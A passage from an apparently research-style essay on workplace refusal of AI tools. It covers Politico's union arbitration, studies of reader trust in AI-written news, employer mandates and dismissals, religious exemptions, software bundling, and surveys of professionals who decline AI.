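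A boycott by Politico's journalists would have achieved much less than arbitration. Neither product needed their cooperation, because Live Summaries ran outside the normal publishing system and Report-Builder drew on articles they had already written. Customers could have boycotted the products, but Politico could have ignored them as long as enough others kept paying. QuitGPT's organisers faced the same problem with OpenAI, which had no obligation to respond to them. Because Politico had already agreed to limits on its decisions, the union only had to prove a breach to one arbitrator rather than persuade thousands of readers to leave.

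Politico's contract clause would still let it launch a similar product if it gave notice, bargained and had an editor check the output. Its chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but would keep adopting AI (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). Few journalists have such a clause to enforce, whereas anyone can join a boycott. Only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

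### How readers react to AI-made news

Withholding a byline hurts a publisher only if readers trust AI-made news less and act on that distrust. In a six-country survey published in 2025 by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, 12 percent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 percent for news made entirely by humans. The survey measured general attitudes, and people who are uncomfortable with AI-made news may still read it when it comes up on their phones.

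In a 2023 experiment, the communication researchers Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans AI-written news articles and labelled some as AI-generated. People trusted the labelled articles less, but didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. These people may well be the most likely to pay for a newspaper, in which case the label would cost newspapers more than the average effect suggests.

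But the effect largely disappeared when an article listed its sources. McClatchy's AI summaries link to the original reported stories, which might reassure readers in the same way. If so, the links could replace much of the trust that came with a reporter's name, and a publisher could add them without the reporter's consent.

People may keep reading news they trust less. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues gave 599 people in Switzerland articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or generated entirely by AI. They rated all three kinds about equally. When the researchers then revealed AI's role, people who had been reading the AI articles were more willing to continue than those reading the journalists' versions, perhaps out of curiosity. They were no more willing to read AI-generated news in the future. The AI-rewritten articles are the closest to what McClatchy's tool produces, so the result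 is a problem for a byline strike that relies on readers turning away.

Evidence about what people pay for is scarcer. In a field experiment published in 2025, Filipe Campante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed some readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Those readers trusted the news less afterward, including the Süddeutsche, but their daily visits to its digital content rose 2.5 percent in the short run. After five months, the newspaper had kept 1.1 percent more of the subscribers among them. Fear of AI fakes seems to have made a reputable newspaper more valuable to them.

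This suggests that a newspaper could profit from being visibly made by people, and that a newspaper that publishes unchecked AI text may be giving up an advantage. But the experiment was about fake images, not articles by the paper's own AI. None of the three experiments compared AI stories that carried a reporter's byline with AI stories that did not, which is the difference a byline strike makes.

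McClatchy's own figures don't show whether AI stories drove subscribers away. Executives said in November that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 percent in a year and unique visitors by 39 percent. If both figures cover the same sites, subscribers per visitor rose by about 36 percent (0.83/0.61 ≈ 1.36). Casual visitors disappeared much faster than paying readers, as one would expect if search engines were sending fewer people. Some subscribers may still have left because of the AI stories, and a fair test would compare McClatchy's papers with similar ones that didn't use the tool.

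### The publishers' case

McClatchy's executives argue that they need AI because AI has already damaged their business. They say newspapers, like Wikipedia, are losing visitors to AI answers. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reported that Tony Hunter, McClatchy's chief executive, blamed changes in search for a 40 percent drop in traffic. He attributed half of the drop to people using AI answer engines instead of Google and the other half to Google's own summaries. McClatchy is suing Google's parent company over online advertising.

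Executives see cheap extra stories as a way to win back some of those readers. Nelson told staff that "we need more stories and we need more inventory", and that the tool could find audiences a reporter hadn't thought of. A McClatchy labour negotiator told the Bee's union that the tool would give journalists more time for original reporting, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Some reporters say they have instead lost time correcting its mistakes.

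USA Today Co. makes a similar argument for DeeperDive. MediaPost's *Gannett Uses Taboola DeeperDive To Answer Reader Questions* explains that the company would rather answer readers' questions on its own sites because AI search engines use publishers' work without permission or fair payment. A reader who gets an answer there can still see the paper's advertisements and follow a link to the full story.

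If these tools could reverse the loss of traffic, journalists who delayed them would be putting their own jobs at risk. The west of England's shearmen may have made a similar mistake by keeping machines out while trade moved to Yorkshire. But McClatchy has not shown that its tool brings in more money than it costs. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Statesman's union, said staff asked managers how they knew AI was working and couldn't get an answer. More summaries may also be a poor defence against Google, which can summarise the same stories itself.

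Another reason publishers object to putting limits on AI into contracts is that the technology is changing. The New York Times already forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but its managers were for this reason reluctant to write that rule into a contract. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom whose staff held a one-day strike in April 2026 partly over AI, took the same position. Its chief product officer, Tyson Evans, said it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up."

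This objection is reasonable against a multi-year ban on a particular use, which could look foolish within months. It is weaker against a clause like Politico's, which lets the company introduce any tool once it has given notice, bargained and arranged for a person to check the work.

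## How employers and vendors respond to refusal

Politico's journalists got two AI products shut down because their employer had signed a contract that limited its choices. Most employers have no such contract. They can respond to a worker who refuses a tool by encouraging or ordering them to use it, dismissing them, or giving the work to a colleague or to the software. AI vendors can also build their tools into programs that staff already use. Any of these responses can shorten or remove the delay that a refusal causes.

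### Encouragement

Far fewer workers go without AI once their employer makes clear that it approves. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots could plausibly help, including accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83 percent of workers had used one for their job, compared with 47 percent where employers did not.

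If encouragement caused the whole difference, it led 36 of every 53 people who would otherwise not have used a chatbot to use one, or about two-thirds. The true share is probably lower, because employers have more reason to encourage chatbots where they are useful, and workers there might have tried them anyway. Someone who starts using a chatbot because the boss approves was probably waiting for permission or had never got round to it, so at most 17 percent of workers at the encouraging workplaces could have been refusing chatbots from the start.

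The polling company Gallup found a similar gap in American organisations that have adopted AI. Among employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use, 78 percent use it frequently, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Here too, causation could run the other way, since a manager whose team already likes AI can easily support it.

### Mandates and monitoring

In March 2025 a large Chinese maker of medical devices gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search the company's technical documents and customer records. After a month only 14.8 percent of them had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short got a warning, and repeat offenders faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

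*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of every query. In April, 31.2 percent of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1 percent did so in May. Including the early users, about 55 percent had now used it. The other 45 percent had sent no queries in those two months, despite the threat of a fine, but the logs don't show how many of them were refusing. The study also had no comparison group without the mandate, and some of the new users might have started anyway.

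Many who complied did so with as little thought as the British nurses who printed standard care plans. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Use jumped as the monthly deadline approached, and 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

In July headquarters cut the target to 100. It announced the change so vaguely that some branches adopted the new target at once while others enforced the old one until at least December. The researchers could therefore compare branches using different targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, and about 90 percent of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. Sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see, sold 7 percent more.

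This mandate did produce real use, since more than two-thirds of the queries under the higher target were new and related to work. Cutting the target reduced queries by almost a third, mostly by stopping people from wasting time. A company that counted only queries would have mistaken that drop for a setback in deployment.

A short mandate can also change people's minds. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes an experiment that the marketing researcher Cao Xinyu and her colleagues ran with 171 sales employees at an online education company in China. The company's tool suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class, but staff used it for only about 20 percent of prospects, mostly the unpromising ones. For three weeks the researchers required one group to use the tool, barred a second from using it and let a third choose. Staff won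 about as many customers with the tool as on their own, with much less work. Employees who had been forced to use it were more likely to keep using it afterwards, especially if their own results had improved.

That last detail suggests that people had underestimated the tool and changed their minds when they saw it work. Three weeks of compulsory use should therefore persuade people who doubt a tool's quality, if the tool is good, but not people who object to AI on principle.

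Mandates may create resentment over time. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. In the Post's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford said mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to do just enough to comply. "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," he said. He recommends presenting AI as a way for employees to expand their skills, and letting them experiment.

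Box-ticking makes it harder for an employer to learn whether a tool works. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees were exaggerating how much AI had helped them. If so, mandates and monitoring could keep a poor tool in use longer, because its users report benefits it doesn't have. If workers refused openly, the employer would at least know that something was wrong.

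Some companies have begun to put less pressure on staff to use AI. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributed the change to rising costs. Employees who waste tokens to meet a quota add to those costs, so empty compliance may have done more than refusal to end some quotas.

### Dismissals and layoffs

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, fired engineers who did not start using AI when he told them to, according to HRD's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*. Armstrong described the episode on a podcast in August 2025. Colleagues had expected to need a quarter or two to get half the engineers using the company's coding assistants, but he gave everyone until the end of the week. He called those who missed the deadline to a Saturday meeting. Some had a good reason, such as having just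 returned from a trip, and he fired some who did not.

By this account, a threat cut adoption time from months to a few days. However, the engineers only had to set up the tools, and Armstrong did not say how many of those he fired had objected to AI rather than ignored the message. Michelle McKinnon, a Canadian employment lawyer, told HRD that employers in Canada should not copy him because the law there makes such dismissals much harder.

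Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, told Fortune in 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80 percent of his staff within about a year because they would not embrace AI. He said technical employees had resisted most. Widespread refusal did not stop him, though rebuilding most of the company must have been expensive. His is the only public account of what his former employees did.

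Employers can also count AI use among several measures when they choose whom to lay off, which makes it hard to prove that anyone lost a job for refusing. Meta announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit challenges Meta's use of artificial intelligence to make layoff decisions* describes a suit in which 26 people allege that the company tracked and ranked employees' token use and made no allowance for people on protected leave. If that is true, the ranking treated employees who refused to use AI the same as those on leave. Meta denies the claims and says people, not AI, made the decisions, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta faces first of its kind lawsuit over alleged AI bias* (2026). The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) reports that in July a judge declined to block the 26 dismissals, noting that the plaintiffs "were not in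 the rooms" where managers chose.

The broadest evidence on layoffs comes from a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 Americans in February 2026. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, reported that 62 percent of people who were unemployed because of a layoff had used AI at most once a year, compared with 50 percent of people in work. That makes the odds of being in the laid-off group about 1.6 times as high for non-users:

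(62/38) / (50/50) ≈ 1.6

The gap remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. It was larger in the technology industry, where the predicted probability of a layoff was about 18 percent for people who used AI less than monthly and 6 percent for the rest, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

This correlation has several possible explanations besides employers punishing non-users. A firm in trouble may have bought no AI tools and then cut jobs. Within one industry, people in the roles that managers cut first may also have had the least use for AI. The survey counted only people who were still unemployed, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and quickly found another. If users and non-users lost their jobs equally often but non-users took about 60 percent longer to find new ones, Gallup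 would have found much the same gap.

Some non-users may also never have had access to AI. Only 1 percent of the laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for losing their jobs, though employers may not have told them the reason. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, called AI's role in job cuts an open question, according to NDTV's *Tech workers who use AI less regularly face triple the risk*. Non-users fared worse in the job market, but the survey can't show that refusing AI raises a worker's risk of being laid off.

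### Legal exemptions for one person

American law can protect the jobs of some workers who refuse a technology. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this causes "undue hardship". In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that undue hardship means a substantial burden on the business as a whole. The law also covers some ethical beliefs that don't involve a god, but not political opinions or personal preferences.

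Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large technology and entertainment company in North Carolina, asked in April 2026 for an exemption from using AI and got it in May. She is a Unitarian Universalist and gave environmental and ethical reasons. She now writes and reviews her code by hand, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope’s AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions*. David Durman, the University of Kentucky administrator, took her case as a model. He applied in August, before the university had made AI compulsory, and it approved his request on 25 September.

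No court decided either case, so neither binds other employers. Maus's employer agreed before she had made any legal claim (Sargeant and VanFleteren, *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith*, 2026). Nugent thinks the publicity exaggerated both cases, which amount to managers and staff agreeing on how to do a job (*The right to not use AI at work*, 2026).

Later applicants for an exemption may find it harder to get one. The lawyers Sargeant and VanFleteren expect employees to argue that AI is a convenience if people did the same job successfully without it. They advise employers to write skill with particular AI tools into job descriptions and to record how much an exemption would reduce productivity. That loss grows as the tools improve, and letting an engineer write code by hand may become a substantial burden even for a sympathetic employer.

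A stronger precedent involves an older technology, the hand scanner. In 2015 a federal jury found against a coal company that had refused to exempt a worker from scanning his hand to record attendance. He believed that using the scanner would associate him with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. The company had already let employees with injured hands type a number on a keypad, so it could have exempted him at almost no cost. The case cost the company nearly $600,000, according to National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026), but it could go on scanning everyone else.

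A refuser in Britain would probably rely on the Equality Act 2010, which protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Personnel Today's *Belief discrimination* explains that tribunals use a test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about a belief in a moral duty to prevent climate change. The person must genuinely hold the belief. The belief must be more than an opinion based on current information, concern a weighty part of human life, be cogent and serious, and deserve respect in a democratic society.

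No tribunal appears to have ruled on opposition to AI. An objection to AI's environmental cost resembles the belief in *Grainger*, while a fear of losing one's job to AI probably would not qualify. One tribunal held that a woman's fear of catching Covid-19 was not a philosophical belief (Local Government Lawyer, *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief*). The refuser's conduct must also be "intimately linked" to the belief, a requirement that Hornsey, Meyer and Larter (2026) discuss in their account of a recent appeal ruling. Refusing to use AI is a very direct expression of the belief that using it is wrong. But British employers have no general duty to accommodate beliefs, and they can defend a rule that applies to everyone by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

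American workers whose objections are not religious may have some protection if they act together. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* warns employers that federal labour law may cover employees who jointly raise concerns about AI, even without a union. The law covers complaints and full strikes much better than a refusal to do one part of the job, which it generally does not protect.

### Does an exemption slow deployment?

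An exemption stops one person from using a tool but can make it easier to deploy the tool to everyone else. Yona (2026) reports in *A Win for the Human(ist)s* that Durman still has to attend meetings and submit documents on platforms that use AI. In *Employers should prepare for religious objections to workplace AI use*, the law firm FordHarrison lists passing an objector's AI-dependent tasks to colleagues as one of several options. The tool would then do the same amount of work as before.

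By exempting an employee, the employer also avoids a fight like the one Lapointe and Rivard studied at a Canadian hospital, where the board barred six doctors for refusing its new system. An exempted employee has much less reason to organise colleagues. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Durman saying he is "not trying to affect other people’s work."

Exemptions could slow deployment if many people asked for them. Maus's success encouraged Durman, and Pope Leo XIV's warning about AI in May 2026 may encourage some of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics to request one. Devjani Mishra, a lawyer for employers quoted in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026), said her clients were already receiving such requests. But in the diffusion model with typical values, the halfway point of adoption is delayed by a month only if about one percent of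 a profession refuses, and only a handful of exemptions are public. When there are so few, an exemption probably makes deployment slightly smoother, although nobody appears to have compared employers that granted one with employers that refused.

### The penalty for using AI

Employees who use AI also take a risk, because others may think less of them. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll tested this in four experiments with more than 4,400 people, published in 2025. Participants expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI. Other participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while managers who often used it preferred candidates who did. The penalty also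 shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

Samuel Meyers and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly*. They asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but had no basis for judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68 percent chance of being trusted, compared with 24 percent for those who had, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*. The gap is probably smaller in an office, where supervisors can usually read the report and have worked with the employee before.

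The penalty gives people as much reason to hide their AI use as to avoid AI. In an office where the boss demands AI use but distrusts the results, an employee may do best by reporting plenty of use in general and admitting to none in any particular document. Hidden use could still slow a tool's spread, because people can't copy what they don't see their colleagues doing. In the diffusion model, this lowers q, the strength of imitation. The effect should fade as the growing number of managers who use AI changes how users are judged, if Reif and her colleagues are right that these managers judge other users more kindly.

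Some managers have limited AI themselves. Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI from internal communications because her staff sent her so many AI-written messages. The ban reduced AI use at her company more than one employee's refusal would have.

### AI inside programs staff already use

Vendors can take away an employer's choice of whether to buy a tool by including it in a product the employer already pays for. Until January 2025, a business that wanted Google's Gemini assistant in its email and documents paid about $20 a month extra per person. Google then included Gemini in its standard business plans and raised the monthly price of a common one from $12 to $14 per person. An employer could previously save the $20 by not buying Gemini for someone who refused it, but now pays for that person whether or not they use it. The extra $2 per person earns Google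 about as much as selling the add-on to a tenth of the staff would have.

Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions the same month and raised the American price by $3 a month. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them that they could keep their old plan without Copilot at the old price. The regulator said customers saw that option only after they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The lawsuit made it easier for customers to refuse to pay for Copilot, but it did not challenge Microsoft's right to put AI in its main plan.

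Bundling raises the share of cases in which a tool is available (d in the earlier formula for how many decisions a tool changes) to nearly 1. Bundling alone doesn't make anyone read the output, but refusing the tool, which used to require no action, now means finding and switching off each feature. Durman disables Gemini in his Google searches and as many other AI features as he can, but he can't switch off the ones his colleagues use, such as software that transcribes a meeting he attends.

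Bundling also makes deployment figures less informative, because a vendor can count every subscriber as having AI, including those who refuse to use it.

### When software can do the whole job

All of these responses assume that the employer wants the refuser to use the tool. If the software can do the work alone, the employer may not need her to. The earlier formula for the number of refusers who can stop a system, n + s − k + 1, shows the effect. Three refusers can stop a claims office that has ten clerks (n), needs eight (k) and can find no substitutes (s). If software lets four clerks do the same work, k falls to 4 and it takes seven refusers. If the software needs no clerks at all, the formula gives

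10 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 11

There are only ten clerks, so they could not stop the work even if they all refused.

Most earlier machines still needed workers to run them. A threshing machine needed a crew to feed it and clear the straw, and a shearing frame needed someone to tend it. The computers at Wapping needed electricians and journalists willing to cross a picket line. Workers who refused to run such a machine could leave it idle until the owner found and trained other people. Many AI tools still work this way. A program that suggests wording to a lawyer does nothing if no lawyer opens it. But an AI agent that handles a customer's complaint from start to finish needs nobody in the complaints department to operate it, and a clerk who refuses to work with it may only make it easier for her employer to replace her with the software.

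Workers whose jobs include several tasks keep some leverage because they can withhold the tasks that the software can't yet do. That leverage shrinks as the software improves. Laws that require a licensed person to make a decision can also preserve some leverage.

Replacing people with software can go wrong for reasons unrelated to refusal. The payments company Klarna cut its staff from about 5,500 to 3,400 while promoting its use of AI. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the chatbot's work was "lower quality" and said the company would hire human customer service agents again, according to the newsletter AI Central. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a company trying this now might not have to reverse it.

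Courts can make replacing workers more expensive. A Chinese court ruled that a technology firm had illegally fired a man who refused a demotion after AI took over his job, as Swezey (2026) reported. He had objected to the demotion, not the technology, and the ruling did not require the firm to stop using AI for his old work.

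## Who declines to use AI at work, and why

An employer can easily work around a few refusers, so the effect of refusal depends partly on how many there are. Adoption surveys count all non-users, many of whom have no AI tool at work or no use for one, so they don't directly show how many people refuse.

### How many people use AI at work

When Gallup first asked American employees about AI in 2023, 21 percent used it in their jobs at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The share using it at least a few times a year rose from 40 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 45 percent in the third (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*), and reached 50 percent in a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). The other half used AI once a year or not at all. By August 2026, the share of users was 53 percent, and 32 percent used AI at least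 a few times a week (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Growth in the share of people using AI slowed from about 3.3 points a quarter between the second quarter of 2025 and February 2026 to about 1.5 points a quarter in the following six months. Growth in the share using it at least a few times a week slowed less, from about 3 points a quarter to 2. Refusers could have slowed the growth in users by limiting how high the share can go, but the same slowdown could occur if few people whose jobs involve much reading or writing were left to start using AI.

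In a second survey, which covered only generative AI, Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reported that 45.2 percent of workers aged 18 to 64 used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent in November 2025. Workers used it for only 6.3 percent of total work hours, so many people counted as users still do nearly all their work without it.

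AI use at work varies widely by industry. In August 2025 it was 76 percent in technology, 57 percent in professional services, 37 percent in healthcare and 33 percent in retail, according to HR Grapevine (2025). These gaps probably have more to do with the work than with opposition to AI, since a shop assistant has fewer documents to summarise than a programmer. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already.

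Most surveys of single professions are older. The figures below come from the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association, the Reuters Institute, and Gallup with the Walton Family Foundation. They can't be used to rank the professions, because each survey defined AI use differently.

| Group | Date | People surveyed | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors | 2024 | 1,183 | 66%, up from 38% in 2023 |
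| American lawyers | 2024 | about 500 | 30%, up from 11% in 2023 |
| British journalists | 2024 | 1,004 | 56% at least weekly |
| American public-school teachers | 2025 | 2,232 | 60% during the school year |

No equally good figure seems to exist for nurses. The closest is the 37 percent for healthcare, which covers everyone from surgeons to receptionists. In professions with figures for two years, AI use rose steeply, but many people in a profession can still refuse AI while use grows among the rest.

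### Non-users who have access to AI

In February 2026, Gallup came closer to measuring refusal by asking people why they didn't use AI that their employer made available. People could give more than one reason: 46 percent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 percent were ethically opposed to AI, and 43 percent worried about privacy and security. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, and about a fifth felt unprepared to use it well.

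People who used AI only occasionally gave some of the same answers. Thirty-six percent preferred their current methods, and 38 percent worried about privacy. Gallup found that ethical concerns and doubts about AI's usefulness set apart the people who never used it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many Americans have AI at work and avoid it while objecting on ethical grounds. In February, 41 percent of employees said their organisation had adopted AI. Suppose a quarter of them never used it. The share of the whole workforce would then be

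0.41 × 0.25 × 0.43 ≈ 0.044

or about 4 percent. The quarter is an assumption, and the result would double if half of them never used AI. Some of these people would also have had no use for the tool even if they had approved of it. If 4 percent of a profession refused permanently, the diffusion model with typical values gives a delay of about five months in reaching half the profession. Nobody could pick out a group this small in Gallup's figures, which rose by eight points in the year to August 2026.

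Surveys of users also miss people who refuse AI for particular tasks. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told O'Brien and Sanders that she used AI every week for mundane tasks, so Gallup would count her as a user. But she said she made her own PowerPoint slides because she had spent time developing that skill.

### Engineers and scientists

Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. About 21 percent did not use generative AI at work, and 38 of them explained why. The most common reason was a lack of skills or time, given by 23 percent. Another 21 percent had no need for the tools, 19 percent thought the tools weren't good enough, and 13 percent mentioned security. About 10 percent said that regulations or their employer's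 policy restricted AI, so they were kept from using it rather than refusing it.

Fewer than 10 percent of the 38 non-users, or at most three people, gave privacy or ethics as their reason. That is under 2 percent of everyone surveyed. Most of the non-users lacked time, skill or need. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for engineers in general.

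Scientists who write code objected more often. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed 868 of them in the summer of 2025, mostly at American universities. They asked those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had given up on them, for their reasons, and 210 replied. Five reasons were almost equally common:

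- Forty-five people wanted to develop their own programming skills or remain self-reliant.
- Forty-five had ethical concerns.
- Forty-two didn't have enough programming work, or hard enough work, to need the tools.
- Forty-one said the tools didn't save them time.
- Forty said the tools made too many mistakes.

The most common ethical concerns were the environment, which 25 people mentioned, and how AI companies behave, which 24 mentioned. Some said that training models on other people's work is theft. About 5 percent of the 868 people raised ethical concerns.

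Many of those who wanted to be self-reliant had no moral objection to AI, but they also refused it because they expected to learn less if a machine wrote the code. More experienced programmers also used AI slightly less often, so a lack of technical ability can't be the main reason scientists avoid it. The survey predates much of the recent improvement in coding tools, which has probably won over some of the people who complained about mistakes.

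### French academics

In *L'auto-efficacité numérique comme fondement d'un cadre d'usage des IA génératives*, Tali Otmani (2026) sorted 265 university teachers and researchers in France into three groups, using answers collected between February 2024 and July 2025. Users of generative AI made up 35.8 percent. The largest group, 41.1 percent, were cautious non-users, who typically said they hadn't had the time, training or opportunity to try it. Some said they intended to learn.

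The remaining 23 percent were critics who had decided against using AI tools. Some distrusted answers without sources, some objected to the energy the tools consumed, and one did not want to help train AI. Tali Otmani also counted people who saw no benefit in the tools in this group, so fewer than 23 percent objected on principle.

Tali Otmani asked everyone how confident they were in handling technical problems, keeping to their teaching goals and running digital assessments. Only three of the 61 critics scored low on all three, compared with 25 of the 109 cautious non-users. Training might therefore persuade many of the cautious group to use AI, but most critics did not lack confidence with technology in general.

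An adoption survey would have shown only that 64 percent of these academics didn't use AI. Counting all the non-users as refusers would have overstated refusal almost threefold.

### Visual artists

Professional artists are the clearest case of widespread refusal. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 illustrators, designers, animators and other visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent of them strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work.

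The true figures for artists in general are probably lower. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through one author's social network and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with grievances. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the surveys of engineers and scientists.

Many of these artists still couldn't keep AI out of their work. Forty-five percent came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and only 6 percent never did. Some clients sent AI images for the artist to build on, so even when the artist refused to use AI, the client had already used it in place of early sketches. Other artists had to keep switching off new AI features in Photoshop, and one illustrator had stopped using Adobe's products altogether.

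Some artists also avoided AI to comply with a client's wishes. About a third of the artists said that clients or superiors discouraged AI, a third said they were encouraged to use it, and the rest reported neither or mixed messages. Those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers, and the clients were worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said publishers strictly enforced rules against AI, while advertisers were less strict. An illustrator who works for such a publisher would have to avoid AI even if she liked it.

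### Why doctors and lawyers hold back on different tasks

People in medicine and law may hold back because of what a mistake would cost them, whatever they think of AI. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people about AI in their fields: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in the public sector and two in law. They identified four influences on whether a professional uses a tool that is available:

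- the person's own experience and preferences
- what the person believes about the tool's quality
- the consequences for the person, such as legal liability or extra work
- the effects on others, such as patients, clients and the employer

People interviewed by Yu and colleagues said that using AI to search and analyse large collections of documents was common in journalism, law and the public sector but rare in medicine, although doctors also spend a lot of time reading patients' histories. A journalist often covers unfamiliar subjects and may get only a mild reprimand for a mistake at the research stage. A doctor's mistake may harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit, and it is unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable. Doctors also have older tools that researchers have validated, such as established risk scores.

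People accept AI more readily when they can easily check its output. One public-health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work. A criminal lawyer had no good way to challenge a risk score, whereas a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness.

Interviewees in medicine, journalism and the public sector described using AI to adapt messages for particular audiences, for example to put medical language into plainer words, but neither lawyer did. Yu and colleagues suggest that lawyers value direct communication because persuasion is a large part of what clients pay them for.

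Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana interviewed by O'Brien and Sanders, did almost the reverse. She used ChatGPT to make letters and emails more diplomatic, but found AI unreliable for legal research because it made things up. The four influences can explain her choices too, since she can read a letter before she sends it, and a court may punish her for citing a case that doesn't exist. Because the framework can explain opposite choices, it is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which tasks a profession will refuse. Two lawyers are also far too few to establish how a profession behaves.

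AI tools can also fit a job badly for reasons other than liability. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often used AI, including a physician, a radiologist and a legal manager. The tools missed things these people took for granted about their projects and clients, and making up for this took extra work. If regular users find this frustrating, some of their colleagues have probably given up on the tools for the same reason.

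### Does stronger objection go with slower uptake?

If refusal noticeably slowed the spread of AI, then among jobs where AI is equally useful and the rules are similar, uptake should be slower where objections are stronger. No published comparison appears to show this for any profession or country.

Artists come closest to refusing AI on principle, since they object strongly to it and use it very little. But several had tried image generators and got no usable work from them, and many have clients who forbid AI. Comparing illustrators who work for publishers with those who work for advertisers might separate the artists' own objections from their clients' rules, but Jiang and colleagues' survey was not designed to make that comparison.

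Journalists who think AI is bad for their profession may still use it for tasks such as transcribing interviews. In the Reuters Institute's survey of British journalists, 62 percent saw AI as a large threat to journalism, yet 56 percent used it at least weekly.

Worry about technology and use of AI have also risen together in the United States. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Use of AI grew by about as much over the same period. Workers can fear losing their jobs to AI without objecting to it, and that fear can be a reason to learn the tools. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, told O'Brien and Sanders that he used AI regularly and believed it could soon replace him.

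Across countries, trust in AI is correlated with its use at work. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and a larger share of employees in emerging economies used it regularly at work. However, online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger and better-educated people, who would probably use AI more anyway. Using AI may also lead people to trust it. In Yu and colleagues' interviews, people in all four fields described warming to AI as they saw more of it.

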